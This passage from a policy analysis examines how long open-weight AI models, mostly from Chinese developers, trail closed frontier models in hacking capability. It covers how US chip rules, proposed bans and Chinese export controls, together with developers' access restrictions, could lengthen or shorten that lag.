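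The time a model spends inside the company before release adds to the head start. If a developer keeps a model for four months and open models trail public releases by five, open-model users get the capability nine months after it first existed. Defenders benefit from the extra months only if someone warns them. In this case, the two companies had planned to move their own systems to newer cryptography over several years, and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

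Outsiders also can't distill an unreleased model, because they can't collect its answers. Vetted access gives some of the same protection. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that in September OpenAI said it would release its Astra model broadly but initially limit its strongest hacking capabilities to trusted testers.

Other people can still make the same discovery when a lab holds a model back. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge that "American labs are not the only research labs". They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from finding similar weaknesses.

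Closed developers hold models back for testing, which also makes open models look closer to the frontier than they are. Lambert estimates that Z.ai releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. He thinks this is probably the biggest reason Chinese developers stay close to the public frontier, since they can keep improving their models during the months American companies spend testing. If he is right, the public lag is short partly because closed developers are cautious, and the lag would grow if they released models sooner.

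### Government action

The US measure most likely to lengthen the lag is a Commerce Department chip rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires licences in order to limit Chinese companies' access to large amounts of advanced US computing power in overseas data centres. Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that the company expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses overseas access entirely, The Business Times reported. The rule could delay GLM-5.5 until early 2027 or later.

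Fewer releases lengthen the average lag even if each new model is as close to the frontier as before. If Moonshot were the only leading open developer and each major release arrived two months behind, the average lag would be five months with releases every six months and eight months with releases once a year. In practice, releases from Z.ai, DeepSeek and Amazon would fill some of the gaps. But a developer short of computing power would probably also release models that are further behind.

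Other US proposals target the use of Chinese models. The *China FIREWALL Act of 2026*, a House bill introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from using them or buying software built on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill would have the Pentagon ban models from ten named companies, including Moonshot and Z.ai, and any models substantially derived from those. As of mid-October, neither bill had become law, and Zhou found no general ban on Chinese open models and no trade blacklisting of their developers over distillation. Chinese developers might lose some customers under these bills, but attackers could still download the same models. In August, Axios reported that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models themselves.

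China could have a more direct effect because the leading open developers are based there. On 16 October its government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft exempts technology already released as open source and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. As written, the controls would probably change the lag very little. But even a simple licensing step could let the government delay or stop a model whose hacking ability worried officials.

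### How restrictions affect the lag

Restrictions can lengthen the lag, though people who make the displacement argument usually treat it as fixed. When a closed developer blocks requests for exploits or offers a model only to vetted users, it also withholds material that open developers could train on. Suppose this lengthens the lag for some capability from five months to seven. If everyone who is denied the closed model switches to an open one as soon as it catches up, a year-long restriction would keep 58% of its benefit (seven months of twelve) instead of 42% (five of twelve).

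Restrictions can also shorten the lag by sending customers to open developers, who can spend some of the revenue on their next model. Developers earn nothing when people download their weights, but Z.ai sells subscriptions, access through its own service and installations on customers' computers. Lambert cites reports that Z.ai's revenue had reached $1 billion a year.

Restrictions probably account for only a small part of this demand. Augusto Marietti, chief executive of the software company Kong, told Axios that open-weight use had surged because flagship models were "too expensive". Mozilla's Raffi Krikorian said cheaper models could cost up to 50 times less for routine tasks. Most of the revenue also comes from legitimate users, since a criminal who runs downloaded weights pays the developer nothing. A restriction that blocks attackers without frustrating legitimate users would therefore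 send little money to open-weight developers.

The two effects also work at different speeds. Withholding answers deprives open developers of training material immediately, while extra revenue helps them build a better model only after they have spent it on chips and staff. The November rule makes those chips harder for Chinese developers to get, however much revenue they have.
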